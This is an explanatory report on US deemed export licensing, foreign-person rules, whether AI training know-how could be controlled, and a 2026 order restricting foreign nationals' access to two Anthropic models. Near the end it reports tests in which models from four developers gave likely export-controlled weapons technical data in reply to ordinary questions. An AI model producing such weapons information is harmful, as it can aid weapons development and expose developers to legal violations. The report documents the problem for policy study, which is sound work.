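# Deemed Export Licensing and Foreign Nationals' Access to AI Know-How

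## What a deemed export is

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats the release as an export to that person's country, so the company or university responsible may need a government license first. According to *Deemed Export*, a New Mexico Consortium guidance page for researchers, an engineer who passes infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may face the same rules as one who sends it to China. The idea reached AI companies in June 2026, when a government order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from two of Anthropic's AI models.

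### The rule and the reason for it

Three US departments handle most export controls, as Cremean (2025) sets out in *AI Export Controls*. The Treasury runs sanctions. The State Department licenses weapons exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military (or terrorist, or law-enforcement) applications, under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Within Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licenses and writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

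The Commerce Control List is the center of the EAR. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which determines which countries an item needs a license for. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and seldom need a license.

The deemed export rule is in two short paragraphs of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. Paragraph (a)(2) defines "export" to include releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. This does not include object code, the compiled form of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read. Under paragraph (b), the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Congress wrote the same idea into the 2018 Act, whose definition of "export", published on govinfo, covers both shipment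 abroad and release to a foreign person in the United States.

Only some deemed exports need a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an employer must apply for one when it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license. An employer may therefore need a license to share a file with one engineer but not with another. One of the standing exceptions in the EAR may remove the requirement. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

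BIS states explicitly that a company may employ anyone authorized to work in the United States, and that the deemed export license requirement applies only to what the company then shows them. In practice, hiring and access are harder to separate, since an engineer who cannot see a design can contribute little to it.

BIS justifies the rule in the same document by arguing that there is "no more effective way" to disclose sensitive technical information, such as design know-how, than working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. This seems right. A colleague picks up a great deal in a year of shared work that a blueprint leaves out, and a rule that covered only shipments would miss it. But while the argument explains why a government would want to control what people learn at work, it doesn't explain why nationality should decide who needs a license, because a citizen or a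 green card holder learns just as much from the same work.

The rule is older than the Act. It dates back at least to 1996, when the Commerce Department added Part 734, which contains it, to the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Export Administration Regulations; Editorial Revisions, Clarifications, and Corrections*. An earlier wording, preserved in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, treated a release as an export to the foreign national's "home country or countries". The plural left it unclear what an employer should do about someone with two passports. BIS's general policy, already in its FAQs before 2013, was that the latest status counts. In June 2016, BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* put that test into the regulation. It also rewrote the definitions of "technology", "release" and "foreign person", partly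 to bring them closer to the terms in the ITAR.

### Who counts as a foreign person

An individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law, a category that covers refugees and people with asylum. BIS lists tourists, students, scholars, businesspeople, airline staff and diplomats as examples of foreign persons. Most of the skilled workers whom US technology companies recruit from abroad are also foreign persons. *What is the definition of a US vs. a foreign person?*, a North Dakota State University page for staff, lists holders of H-1B and L-1 work visas, J-1 exchange visas and F-1 student visas with practical training.

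Length of residence does not affect whether someone is a foreign person. An engineer who has spent fifteen years in California on temporary visas is a foreign person until the day they get a green card, even though getting it changes nothing about their loyalties or contacts.

The EAR assigns a foreign person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS gives the example of an Indian national. If the person becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom, a release to them is a release to the United Kingdom, even when they travel to Germany or come to the United States, as long as they keep their British status. If they become a British citizen and keep their Indian citizenship, the British citizenship governs because it is more recent. On the text of paragraph (b), a release to a British citizen who later acquired permanent residency in China would count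 as a release to China.

BIS looks past the most recent document in two situations. The first is when a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of signs that they are involved with a missile or nuclear program. The employer can then ask BIS for a ruling, and BIS examines the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page still describes this practice. The second situation involves the Entity List, a roster of foreign organizations that face extra license requirements. In one of BIS's examples, an Indian researcher on sabbatical from a listed organization wants to join a US firm's training program. The firm needs a license even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one, because the researcher still works for the listed organization and releasing technology to an employee counts as releasing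 it to the employer. In another example, an Indian national spent three years at a listed organization but has since left, and BIS asks only whether the technology needs a license for India. Resigning is enough to remove the extra requirement, which is a little odd if the concern is where a person's contacts are.

The State Department's arms rules define a foreign person in much the same way but assign countries far more broadly. Under the ITAR, a release of technical data in the United States is an export to every country in which the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", in the text that CustomsMobile reproduces. Boston College's *Key Definitions* sets the two tests next to each other for its researchers: the EAR take the most recent country, the ITAR take all of them. (North Dakota State's page describes the ITAR test as one of birthplace and current citizenship.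 The regulation refers to citizenship, though for most people the two come to the same thing.)

The gap may narrow, because the State Department has proposed counting only the citizenships a person holds now, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. As of February 2026, the parallel ITAR provision on releases outside the United States still used the old "has held or holds" wording, according to CustomsMobile.

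### Three readers of one document

Suppose a company in the United States has a design document on the Commerce Control List. The entry requires a license for India and China but not Canada. Three employees want to read the document. The first is an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa, the second is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and the third is a Canadian citizen on a work visa who was born in China and held Chinese citizenship before naturalizing in Canada.

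The Indian citizen is a foreign person, and sharing the document would count as an export to India, so the company needs a license first. The Chinese citizen with the green card is not a foreign person, so there is no deemed export and the company can share the document immediately without notifying anyone. The Canadian is a foreign person whose most recent citizenship is Canadian, so the release counts as an export to Canada and needs no license.

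The table adds what would happen if the document were instead technical data about a weapon, under the ITAR.

| Reader | Foreign person? | Destination under the EAR | License needed in this example? | Destination under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen, H-1B visa | Yes | India | Yes | India |
| Chinese citizen, green card | No | None | No | None |
| Canadian citizen born in China, work visa | Yes | Canada | No | Canada and China |

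So the two people with a Chinese background can read the document freely, while the Indian citizen must wait for a license. The rule is a coherent way to apply country-by-country export policy to people, and it is easy to administer because an employer can settle most cases from a passport and an immigration document. But it looks weak as a way to find the employee most likely to pass a design to a foreign government. The EAR test exempts the green card holder whether or not they have close family in Beijing, and it restricts the Indian citizen for a reason unrelated to their conduct. The ITAR test would take the Canadian's earlier citizenship into account, but it would also exempt the green card holder.

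### AI know-how, and why a government might guard it

AI know-how is unpublished knowledge of how to train and improve AI models. It includes algorithms, recipes for choosing and mixing training data, the settings that make a large training run stable, and the lessons of failed experiments. It differs from model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. Someone with the know-how can train new models, whereas someone who steals the weights has only one model, which will become outdated. A company can also encrypt a file of weights and log every access to it, but much of the know-how is in researchers' heads, and they can share it over lunch, at conferences or with their next employer. This is close to the situation BIS has in mind when it writes about people working side by side.

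AI developers already treat this knowledge as worth hiding from each other. In autumn 2026, the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and agreed to let the company redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

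How much a rival would gain depends on how much of AI progress comes from better methods and how much from more computing power ("compute"). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the two. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a single scale of capability to them, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then assumed that a model's capability $C$ depends on its training compute $F$ and on the quality of its methods $b$:

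$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much capability a given multiplication of compute buys. To estimate it, they looked at families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, where any difference in capability should come from compute alone. The data sufficed for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, and the average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, meanwhile, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. If $b$ goes up by that much, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of

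$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

On this estimate, a training run that takes $10^{26}$ operations one year would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ the next to get the same result. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the paper's figures imply that better methods at fixed compute would have delivered about 0.3 of that, or a bit over half.

These numbers are uncertain, mostly because $k$ rests on so few models. Across the three families, the yearly saving ranges from 1 (no saving) to 50. The estimate is a factor of 5 from the original LLaMA models, 4 from LLaMA 2 and 20 from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the last result but had no strong reason to discard it. They also could not test the method's assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale of compute. Epoch AI, the research group where three of the five authors work, is similarly cautious. Its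 *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that almost all the evidence points to fast progress, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, the most valuable secrets may be ways of preparing data.

Evidence from inside a leading lab supports this more strongly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, which is less than outsiders had generally assumed. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (自由時報, Taiwan's Liberty Times, 2026)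 notes that Anthropic has not published which new algorithms each model used or how much each contributed. The figure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones may well have used more, as a commenter notes in a forum thread started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods.

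The estimates count every improvement, including published ones, so they do not show that secret methods alone are worth a factor of six a year. This objection is serious because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 91% of the total efficiency gain in its experiments to two published changes. One is the move from older recurrent networks (LSTMs) to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is a correction to how developers split compute between a bigger model and more training data (the "Chinchilla" rebalancing). Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both. Most of the other innovations in the experiments brought small gains, together less than a factor of ten. If the next big advance also appears in a paper, a license requirement for unpublished know-how will not contain it.

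Still, that work concentrates on changes to model architecture and takes its figures for other sources of progress, such as better data, from earlier studies. More recent gains seem to owe a lot to other kinds of change. Ho and colleagues note that every model to push the frontier after October 2024 in their data was a reasoning model, a type trained to work through a problem at length before answering. 自由時報 reports that Kaplan's own example of algorithmic progress is reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting feedback. Labs now keep many of the details of such training secret. The secret share of useful methods is probably larger than it was when Google published the Transformer in 2017, though nobody outside the labs can measure it.

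This changes which assets a government needs to protect if it wants to stay ahead of a rival. Cremean observes that US controls on AI have so far concentrated on hardware. Officials can count chips, but if each year's methods let a developer do the same work with a fraction of the chips, a rival who learns those methods needs far fewer chips. backslashN raises the same worry about proposed international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters and let algorithmic progress circulate openly, because the compute that matters may shrink until it is too small to monitor. The people who know the methods then become the asset to protect, and the deemed export rule is a long-standing US control on what a person may learn at work.

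Personnel vetting, in which investigators look at someone's background, contacts, finances and conduct, is the usual way to decide whom to trust with a secret. Deemed export licensing starts with the person's nationality. It can lead to some vetting, since BIS asks applicants for items such as a résumé or the results of a company's background checks, but only for people whose country triggers the requirement, and never for green card holders or U.S. citizens. Could a license requirement still serve to vet the people who hold AI know-how, and how much would it burden the labs that employ them?

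## Which AI know-how the rules can control

As of December 2026, a US lab can explain almost any of its training methods to a foreign colleague without a deemed export license. The methods are subject to the EAR, but no entry on the Commerce Control List covers them. The list had an entry for AI models for 22 months, but it covered only their weights, and BIS never enforced it. BIS could probably write an entry for methods, and the existing rules offer more help with the wording than one might expect. But a workable entry would cover much of what researchers at a leading lab discuss every day.

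### How information becomes controlled technology

*Definitions of Terms*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's current text of Part 772 of the EAR, defines technology broadly, as any information "necessary" for some stage of an item's life, from its design and manufacture to its everyday use and upkeep. The information can take any form, including a conversation, a formula or something a visitor notices while looking at a machine. *Export Controlled Technology*, a guidance page from SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, says that "development" covers all the stages before serial production, such as design, design research and design analyses. An "item" can be software as well as a physical product, so a lab's notes on how to train a model fit the definition.

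The Export Control Reform Act words its definition of technology differently from the regulation. The Act's definition matters mostly for what BIS could do in the future, since the Act sets the limits of the agency's power. A company deciding whether it needs a license today uses the regulation's definition.

Most technology never needs a license, because the requirement applies only if the technology also matches an entry on the control list. The list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each with five groups, lettered A to E, for equipment, production equipment, materials, software and technology. ECCN 3E001, for example, is a technology entry (E) in the electronics category (3). Entries like this usually refer to products elsewhere on the list rather than describing the knowledge itself. A provision called the General Technology Note links the two by controlling technology that is "required"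 for the development, production or use of listed items, "according to the provisions in each Category" (University of Washington, *General Technology Note*).

"Required" is much narrower than "necessary" and refers only to the portion of technology that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a product X that is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can reach 399 MHz at most. With D and E as well, it can pass 400. A factory may need all five to make the product, but only D and E are "required" and therefore controlled. They remain controlled when the factory uses them in a slower product, as BIS notes in its deemed export FAQs.

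Some entries have no performance threshold. The entry for military aircraft applies to aircraft specially designed for military use, and it covers any technology specific to making them military, however minor.

Technology that matches no entry is EAR99, but some requirements can still apply to it. Besides the Entity List rules, export control systems have "catch-all" provisions, which Kolja Brockmann describes in an analysis for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. These provisions cover unlisted technology headed for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. But two colleagues discussing a training run in San Francisco almost never need a license if the technology is EAR99.

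### How publication takes a method out of the rules

Some information is not subject to the EAR at all, not even as EAR99. Section 734.7 excludes anything "published", apart from some encryption software. Information is published if it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, as with journal articles, posts on public websites and talks at conferences that anyone interested can attend. Section 734.8 also excludes technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, even if every journal rejects the work. In its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

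A lab's secret methods fail both tests. The lab hasn't published them, and they don't come from fundamental research in this sense, because the researchers have agreed to let their employer decide what they may disclose. This is true even though much of the work is basic science by ordinary standards. A theorem about training algorithms is outside the EAR if a university mathematician proves it and plans to publish it, but a confidential memo in which a lab employee proves the same theorem is subject to the EAR.

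Some work falls into a gray area because a team at a lab may spend months on a method before anyone decides whether to publish it. The exclusion depends on whether the researchers are free to publish, so a method awaiting a company's permission is probably still subject to the EAR.

A method stops being controlled once the public can get it, no matter who released it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper describing how it had trained its R1 reasoning model with reinforcement learning. If a US lab had been guarding the same technique and it had been on the control list, the control would have ended that day for everyone. An employee who leaked a controlled method might well commit a violation, but it's hard to see how BIS could then stop other people from discussing it. Any control on an AI method therefore lasts only until someone who knows or rediscovers the method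 publishes it. If several labs are pursuing the same idea, that might take only months.

### The entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written only one export control entry for AI models, ECCN 4E091. It created the entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. The entry covered the weights of models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. According to Gibson Dunn's client alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the entry excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

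The second of those exemptions let the threshold move. According to a note in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the regulatory text, a model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than needed to match the most advanced published model on a set of widely used benchmarks. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have raised the threshold and limited the control to models still ahead of it. Above the threshold, exporters needed a license for every destination, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 allies.

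None of this took practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and two days before the deadline the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The text stayed in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. The rule was still in the regulations and unenforced in June 2026, when the government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

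The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50), took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that it formally removes 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Its new provisions concern chips and the data centers that rent them out. The rule names "algorithmic theft" among the threats that advanced models could support, but it addresses this by restricting computing power.

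#### Did it cover a lab's foreign employees?

4E091 applied to deemed exports, but in practice it would have exempted nearly everyone a lab cares about. The license requirement, in § 742.6(a)(13), did not apply to deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. The exemption applied regardless of the employee's nationality, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US lab could have worked with the weights of its best model without a license. The requirement would still have covered outsiders, such as visiting researchers, and people working in the United States for a company based in, say, India.

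The BIS rule did include some controls on people. The text in AGORA sets security conditions for data centers that wanted standing approval to receive chips, including a vetting plan for everyone with access. The conditions barred unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the government, military or an intelligence service of a country in Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which include China and Russia. People who had worked for companies based in those countries needed extra checks on their continuing ties and obligations. This vetting was based on work history and relationships, and it did not use deemed export licenses.

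#### Did it ever cover training methods?

The license requirement applied to a model's parameters, the items in 4E091, and not to the technology required to produce them. One could try to argue that the General Technology Note extended the control to that technology, but the Note operates through the entries in each category. The rule described the neighboring technology entry, 4E001, as covering technology for listed computers and their software, and did not mention technology for making 4E091 models.

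BIS knew that training methods were valuable. The security conditions for approved data centers list "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" next to model weights, as information that needs the highest level of protection under a federal security standard. The rule required data centers to secure these methods but did not require anyone to get a license for them.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified concentrating on weights by arguing that basic model architectures and supporting code are often public, or that a rival can reverse engineer them more easily than it can train new weights. This was reasonable for architectures, but it is much less convincing for data recipes and reinforcement learning methods, which are harder to infer from the finished model.

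The choice of threshold has aged badly for a related reason. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for capability, and better methods weaken that link every year. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations in January 2025 would take about

$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^2} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{24}$$

operations in January 2027. The estimate is rough, but Kaplan's statement of December 2026 points the same way. Had BIS enforced 4E091, it would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, because they took too little compute to train. The know-how that the entry left out was steadily making the entry obsolete.

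### Five kinds of know-how

The table classifies five things that a lab might want to keep from a rival, assuming nobody has published them. The classifications are interpretations of the definitions above, and a lab that wants certainty could ask BIS for a ruling.

| Know-how | Likely classification today | What could bring it under an existing entry |
|---|---|---|
| A new optimizer | EAR99 | Very little, since it works for almost any neural network |
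| A reinforcement learning recipe | EAR99 | Design for a listed product, such as a military aircraft |
| A data mixture | EAR99 | Curation for a listed product, or controlled documents in the data |
| A list of failed experiments | EAR99 | Tests of a listed product, and perhaps not even those |
| Chip-level code | Usually EAR99 | A role in developing or producing listed chips or computers |

Putting 4E091 back would change none of these rows.

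An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. A better one might cut the cost of every model a lab trains, but the wide use that makes it valuable also puts it outside the controls. SIPRI's analysis finds that basic machine learning algorithms have so many applications that they will mostly fail the "required" test, even where the finished model is on a control list. For example, an optimizer that a weapons maker uses to train a targeting system would fail because it isn't peculiarly responsible for the targeting.

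A reinforcement learning recipe sets out which tasks a model practices on, how the lab scores its attempts and how long the training runs. A recipe for a general-purpose model is EAR99. But if a company adapts the recipe to teach a model to fly a particular military drone, the parts peculiar to that purpose could be required technology for a listed product. The information might even fall under the State Department's arms rules instead of the EAR.

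Data are a similar case. A data mixture specifies how much of the training text comes from code, scientific papers, web pages and so on, and how the lab filters it. SIPRI's analysis suggests that data become easier to classify as people label and curate them, because the curation reflects what the developer wants the model to do. A mixture for a general assistant reflects no particular listed purpose. A lab also has to check what the data contain, because a controlled chip design is still controlled when it is part of a training set.

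The list of failed experiments may fall outside the controls, even though it could save a rival months of work and a great deal of computing power. A researcher can pass on any item from it in one sentence ("we tried that, and it fails at scale"). The list plausibly counts as information for development because it records design research. But "required" technology must be peculiarly responsible for achieving the controlled performance, and the failed methods did not achieve it. In the 400 MHz example, the required technologies are D and E, and a memo saying that F and G don't help is neither. Even a lab whose models were on the control list could therefore argue that such a memo needed no license.

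Chip-level code is the only kind of AI know-how that already has relevant entries on the control list. Labs write small programs called kernels to make a chip carry out the main calculations of training as fast as possible. The list covers advanced AI chips under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The text in AGORA lists the companion entries for software and technology, including 3D001, 3E001, 4D090 and 4E001. A kernel helps someone run a finished chip, not make one, so it should ordinarily fall outside the entries for development and production. Entries that cover "use" fit more closely, but the EAR define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has read this to require all six together.

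That changes if the lab helps design its own chips. When a kernel engineer tells a chip designer which circuit to widen, they are discussing the development of a chip that may well be on the list. The same goes for confidential design details that a chip supplier shares with the lab. Even if the know-how matches an entry, the lab would still have to check whether BIS has exempted deemed exports from that particular license requirement, as it did for employees under 4E091.

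### Two routes to a new control

If BIS wanted to control training methods quickly, it could start with a temporary class called 0Y521 and settle the permanent wording later. The EAR reserve this class for items that aren't yet on the list but that BIS, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, believes should be controlled at once, either because they give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The Y stands for the group letter, so training methods would be 0E521. Exporters need a license for every country except Canada, and the classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or writes a permanent entry.

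In January 2020 BIS set a precedent close to AI when it used the class for software specially designed to train neural networks to analyze satellite imagery and similar data automatically. BIS described the software by its functions. Among other things, it had to let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image, and then train a network to find more of them. BIS could describe this training tool in a paragraph, but the control concerned one application, and someone who knew the field could quickly tell whether a product was covered.

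The other route is 50 U.S.C. 4817, the part of the 2018 Act on "emerging and foundational technologies". It directs the government to identify technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls don't cover, and directs Commerce to control them. At a minimum, Commerce must require a license for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, so the requirement would cover China. The government must invite public comment and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would slow its spread.

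BIS tried to begin this process for AI in November 2018, when it asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies. The list covered most of the field, including neural networks and deep learning, reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing. No general control on machine learning followed. The statute's tests help explain why, since a license requirement for "reinforcement learning" would have burdened thousands of US companies to protect knowledge that anyone could find in a textbook.

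Section 4817 fits the problem better today than it did in 2018, because more of the valuable knowledge is now secret and concentrated in a few companies. Its third test is still hard to apply, because officials would have to judge whether a control would slow the spread of methods that they may know little about and that a foreign lab may already have found.

### Can a public rule describe a secret method?

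Both routes lead to the same difficulty, because BIS has to publish what each entry covers. An entry that describes the secret ("optimizers that adjust each layer's step size in the following way") gives foreign developers the idea, or at least shows them where to look. A vague entry ("advanced techniques for training AI models") covers even a bank that is tuning a fraud detector. SIPRI argues that existing controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. It suggests new entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make classification easier. Those entries would help with facial recognition but do little about a general method for training better models.

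The dilemma is real but I would not treat it as fatal, and the control list itself shows why.

The EAR regularly control know-how without describing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, defines a "superalloy" by its performance. The alloy must survive more than 1,000 hours under a load of 400 megapascals at 649 °C and meet a separate standard for strength. A metallurgist can test an alloy against those figures without learning how to make it. Technology entries then reuse the product's description, so the secret method doesn't have to appear in the rule.

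BIS could do the same for AI. It could list models more capable than the best published one, much as the note to 4E091 did, and add a companion entry for technology required to develop them. That wording would not reveal any methods. It would not cover the bank's fraud detector, which isn't near the frontier, or ordinary machine learning, which the exclusion for published information already removes. The EAR also separate "build-to-print" technology, which lets a capable factory make a part from drawings, from the design methodology and detailed know-how behind the drawings. This distinction suits AI because weights resemble the drawings and training methods resemble the know-how.

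This is the best argument for controlling methods, and it is stronger than the usual objection implies, but the word "required" poses a problem. In the 400 MHz example, technologies A, B and C cannot exceed 399 MHz. In AI, a developer with old methods can usually go further by spending more on compute. In Ho and colleagues' formula, $C = k \ln F + b$, enough compute $F$ reaches any target $C^*$, whatever the quality of the methods $b$. A lab could therefore argue that none of its secret methods is peculiarly responsible for reaching a given target.

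An entry could get around this by setting a compute limit as well as a capability level. It would cover models that reach $C^*$ with no more than $F^*$ operations. If published methods have quality $b_0$, then secret methods have to supply the difference:

$$\Delta b = C^* - k \ln F^* - b_0$$

Suppose published methods need $10^{26}$ operations to reach the target, and BIS sets the limit at $2 \times 10^{25}$, a fifth of that. With the average $k$ of 0.168, the difference is $0.168 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.27$, or about eleven months of progress at the rate that Ho and colleagues measured. Methods D and E would close the gap. Such an entry would also become stricter as methods improve, whereas 4E091 grew weaker.

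The numbers would be hard to defend. BIS would need a public estimate of what published methods can do at a given scale, and the existing estimates of $k$ are too uncertain to supply one. Benchmarks are also a weak measure because developers can train for them. A lab can measure a model's capability only once the model exists, but the conversations BIS would want to license take place months earlier, when nobody knows whether the idea will work.

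The breadth of the entry would probably matter more than its precision. If a lab's lead comes from dozens of small improvements, they are jointly responsible for closing the gap, and each would count as required technology. They would stay controlled when a researcher tried them on a small model, for the same reason that D and E stay controlled in a slow chip. The failed experiments might still be uncontrolled unless BIS named them explicitly.

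BIS can avoid public drafting by sending an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on a single company. The letter can name a project or method that a published rule couldn't. But a control that covered a frontier lab's real advantages, whether by letter or by rule, would also cover much of its daily work, and a foreign researcher might need a license to attend an ordinary team meeting.

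## What counts as releasing know-how, and the 2026 order on Anthropic's models

If BIS put a lab's training methods on the control list, the lab would need licenses only for what it released to its foreign staff. Explaining a method in a meeting would be a release, but giving someone the password to a folder they never open would not. It is much harder to decide what counts as a release when an AI model answers questions. The Commerce Department took a very broad view in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from every foreign person in the world.

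### The legal meaning of release

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two ways to release technology or source code. A foreign person can inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or someone can exchange it with them in speech or writing. Answering a foreign colleague's question is therefore a release if the answer conveys the technology or code, even if no file is shared.

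Looking at an item counts as a release only if it reveals know-how. A visitor who walks past a closed machine, for example, doesn't learn how to build one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that when BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. BIS took the same view of theoretical or potential access, because access that nobody uses reveals nothing. An employer therefore doesn't need a license just because a foreign engineer could open a controlled file.

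That changes once somebody uses the access. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, any act that causes a release needs the same authorization as an export to the person who receives the technology, even when people release it to themselves by logging in and reading it. Handing over a password or decryption key also needs authorization if the person doing so knows that an unauthorized release will follow. Access to a file in encrypted form is not a release if the encryption runs end to end, the encryption meets federal standards or is equally effective, and nobody deliberately stores the file in an arms-embargoed country.

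For software, only the release of source code counts as a deemed export. Excluding object code makes sense because a compiled program lets people use a method without showing them how it works, though sending object code abroad is still an export. Labs write much of their training code in languages such as Python, which people can read, so most of what a researcher handles is source code. A lab could let foreign staff run a compiled version of a secret data filter without a deemed export, but they couldn't do much to improve it without reading the code.

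### A working day at a lab

Suppose BIS has listed one of a lab's training methods and requires a license to send it to India. The lab has no license, and one team member is an Indian citizen on an H-1B visa.

She has access to a code repository that contains the method, but she has never opened the relevant files. Under BIS's 2016 position, this is only potential access, and the lab has released nothing. If she opens and reads one of those files, that is a release. Cloning the repository is a harder case because it copies every file to her laptop. The definition of a deemed export covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" source code, so the copy probably counts as one even if she never reads it.

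The lab also needs access logs to show that she never opened the file, in case an investigator later asks. A cautious lab would probably lock the folder, even though the definition of release doesn't require it.

A whiteboard talk is legally much simpler, because explaining a method aloud and drawing it releases it to each foreign person in the room. Not everything in the talk is necessarily controlled, though. "The new optimizer cut our costs by a fifth" discloses a result, whereas an account of how the optimizer adjusts its step sizes discloses technology. Researchers can easily move from one to the other, especially when answering a good question. To comply, the speaker would need to know which listeners are foreign persons, which country each counts as coming from, and where the listed method begins. Such a talk would be the clearest kind of release but also the hardest to police, because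 nobody logs the conversation.

Afterwards, someone summarizes the talk in a chat channel with 300 members. Everyone who reads the message has received the technology in writing. The lab could argue that members who never opened the channel had only potential access. But the sender addressed the message to them, and § 734.15 doesn't specify whether an unread message counts as a release. The message also stays in the channel's history, so the lab could release the method again next year when a new member reads it.

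A falling error curve on a training dashboard shows that training is working, but it probably reveals little about why. If the dashboard also lists the learning rate schedule, the batch size and the share of code in the data, a viewer may be able to read off much of the training recipe. A passing glance at the screen might be the kind of brief look that BIS had in mind in 2016, but it's less clear how to treat a glance by an expert who can take in the important settings in five seconds.

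The lab may also have an internal AI assistant that can search its documents or has been trained on them. Until the Indian engineer asks it about the listed method, she again has only potential access. Once she gets a correct explanation, there seems to be no reason for the law to treat the reply differently from a memo containing the same words. Folder permissions do little to prevent this if the assistant can read files that its user can't, and they do nothing if the lab has trained the information into the model, which can then answer without opening a folder.

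### When a model produces controlled information

A model can also generate controlled information that nobody put into it. In *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published by Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel argue that existing law covers this. Export rules define technology by what the information is for, such as developing or producing a listed item, and don't distinguish between a design from an engineer and the same design from a model.

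Their organization, the Law Reform Institute, worked with an expert on the State Department's arms rules to test models from four leading US developers. Every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapons. The testers used ordinary questions and didn't try to get around safeguards. They didn't build anything to check whether the information was right, so the tests show that the problem exists but don't measure how large it is.

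One objection is that models learn mostly from public text, and published information is outside the rules. Khawam and Schnabel answer that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and that a private reply to one user is not a publication. Their answer seems right for a new design but weaker for a reply that only gathers five facts from five public websites, since each fact is still published and it isn't obvious that combining them creates controlled technology. The objection is also stronger under the EAR than under the arms rules, which recognize fewer ways for information to enter the public domain.

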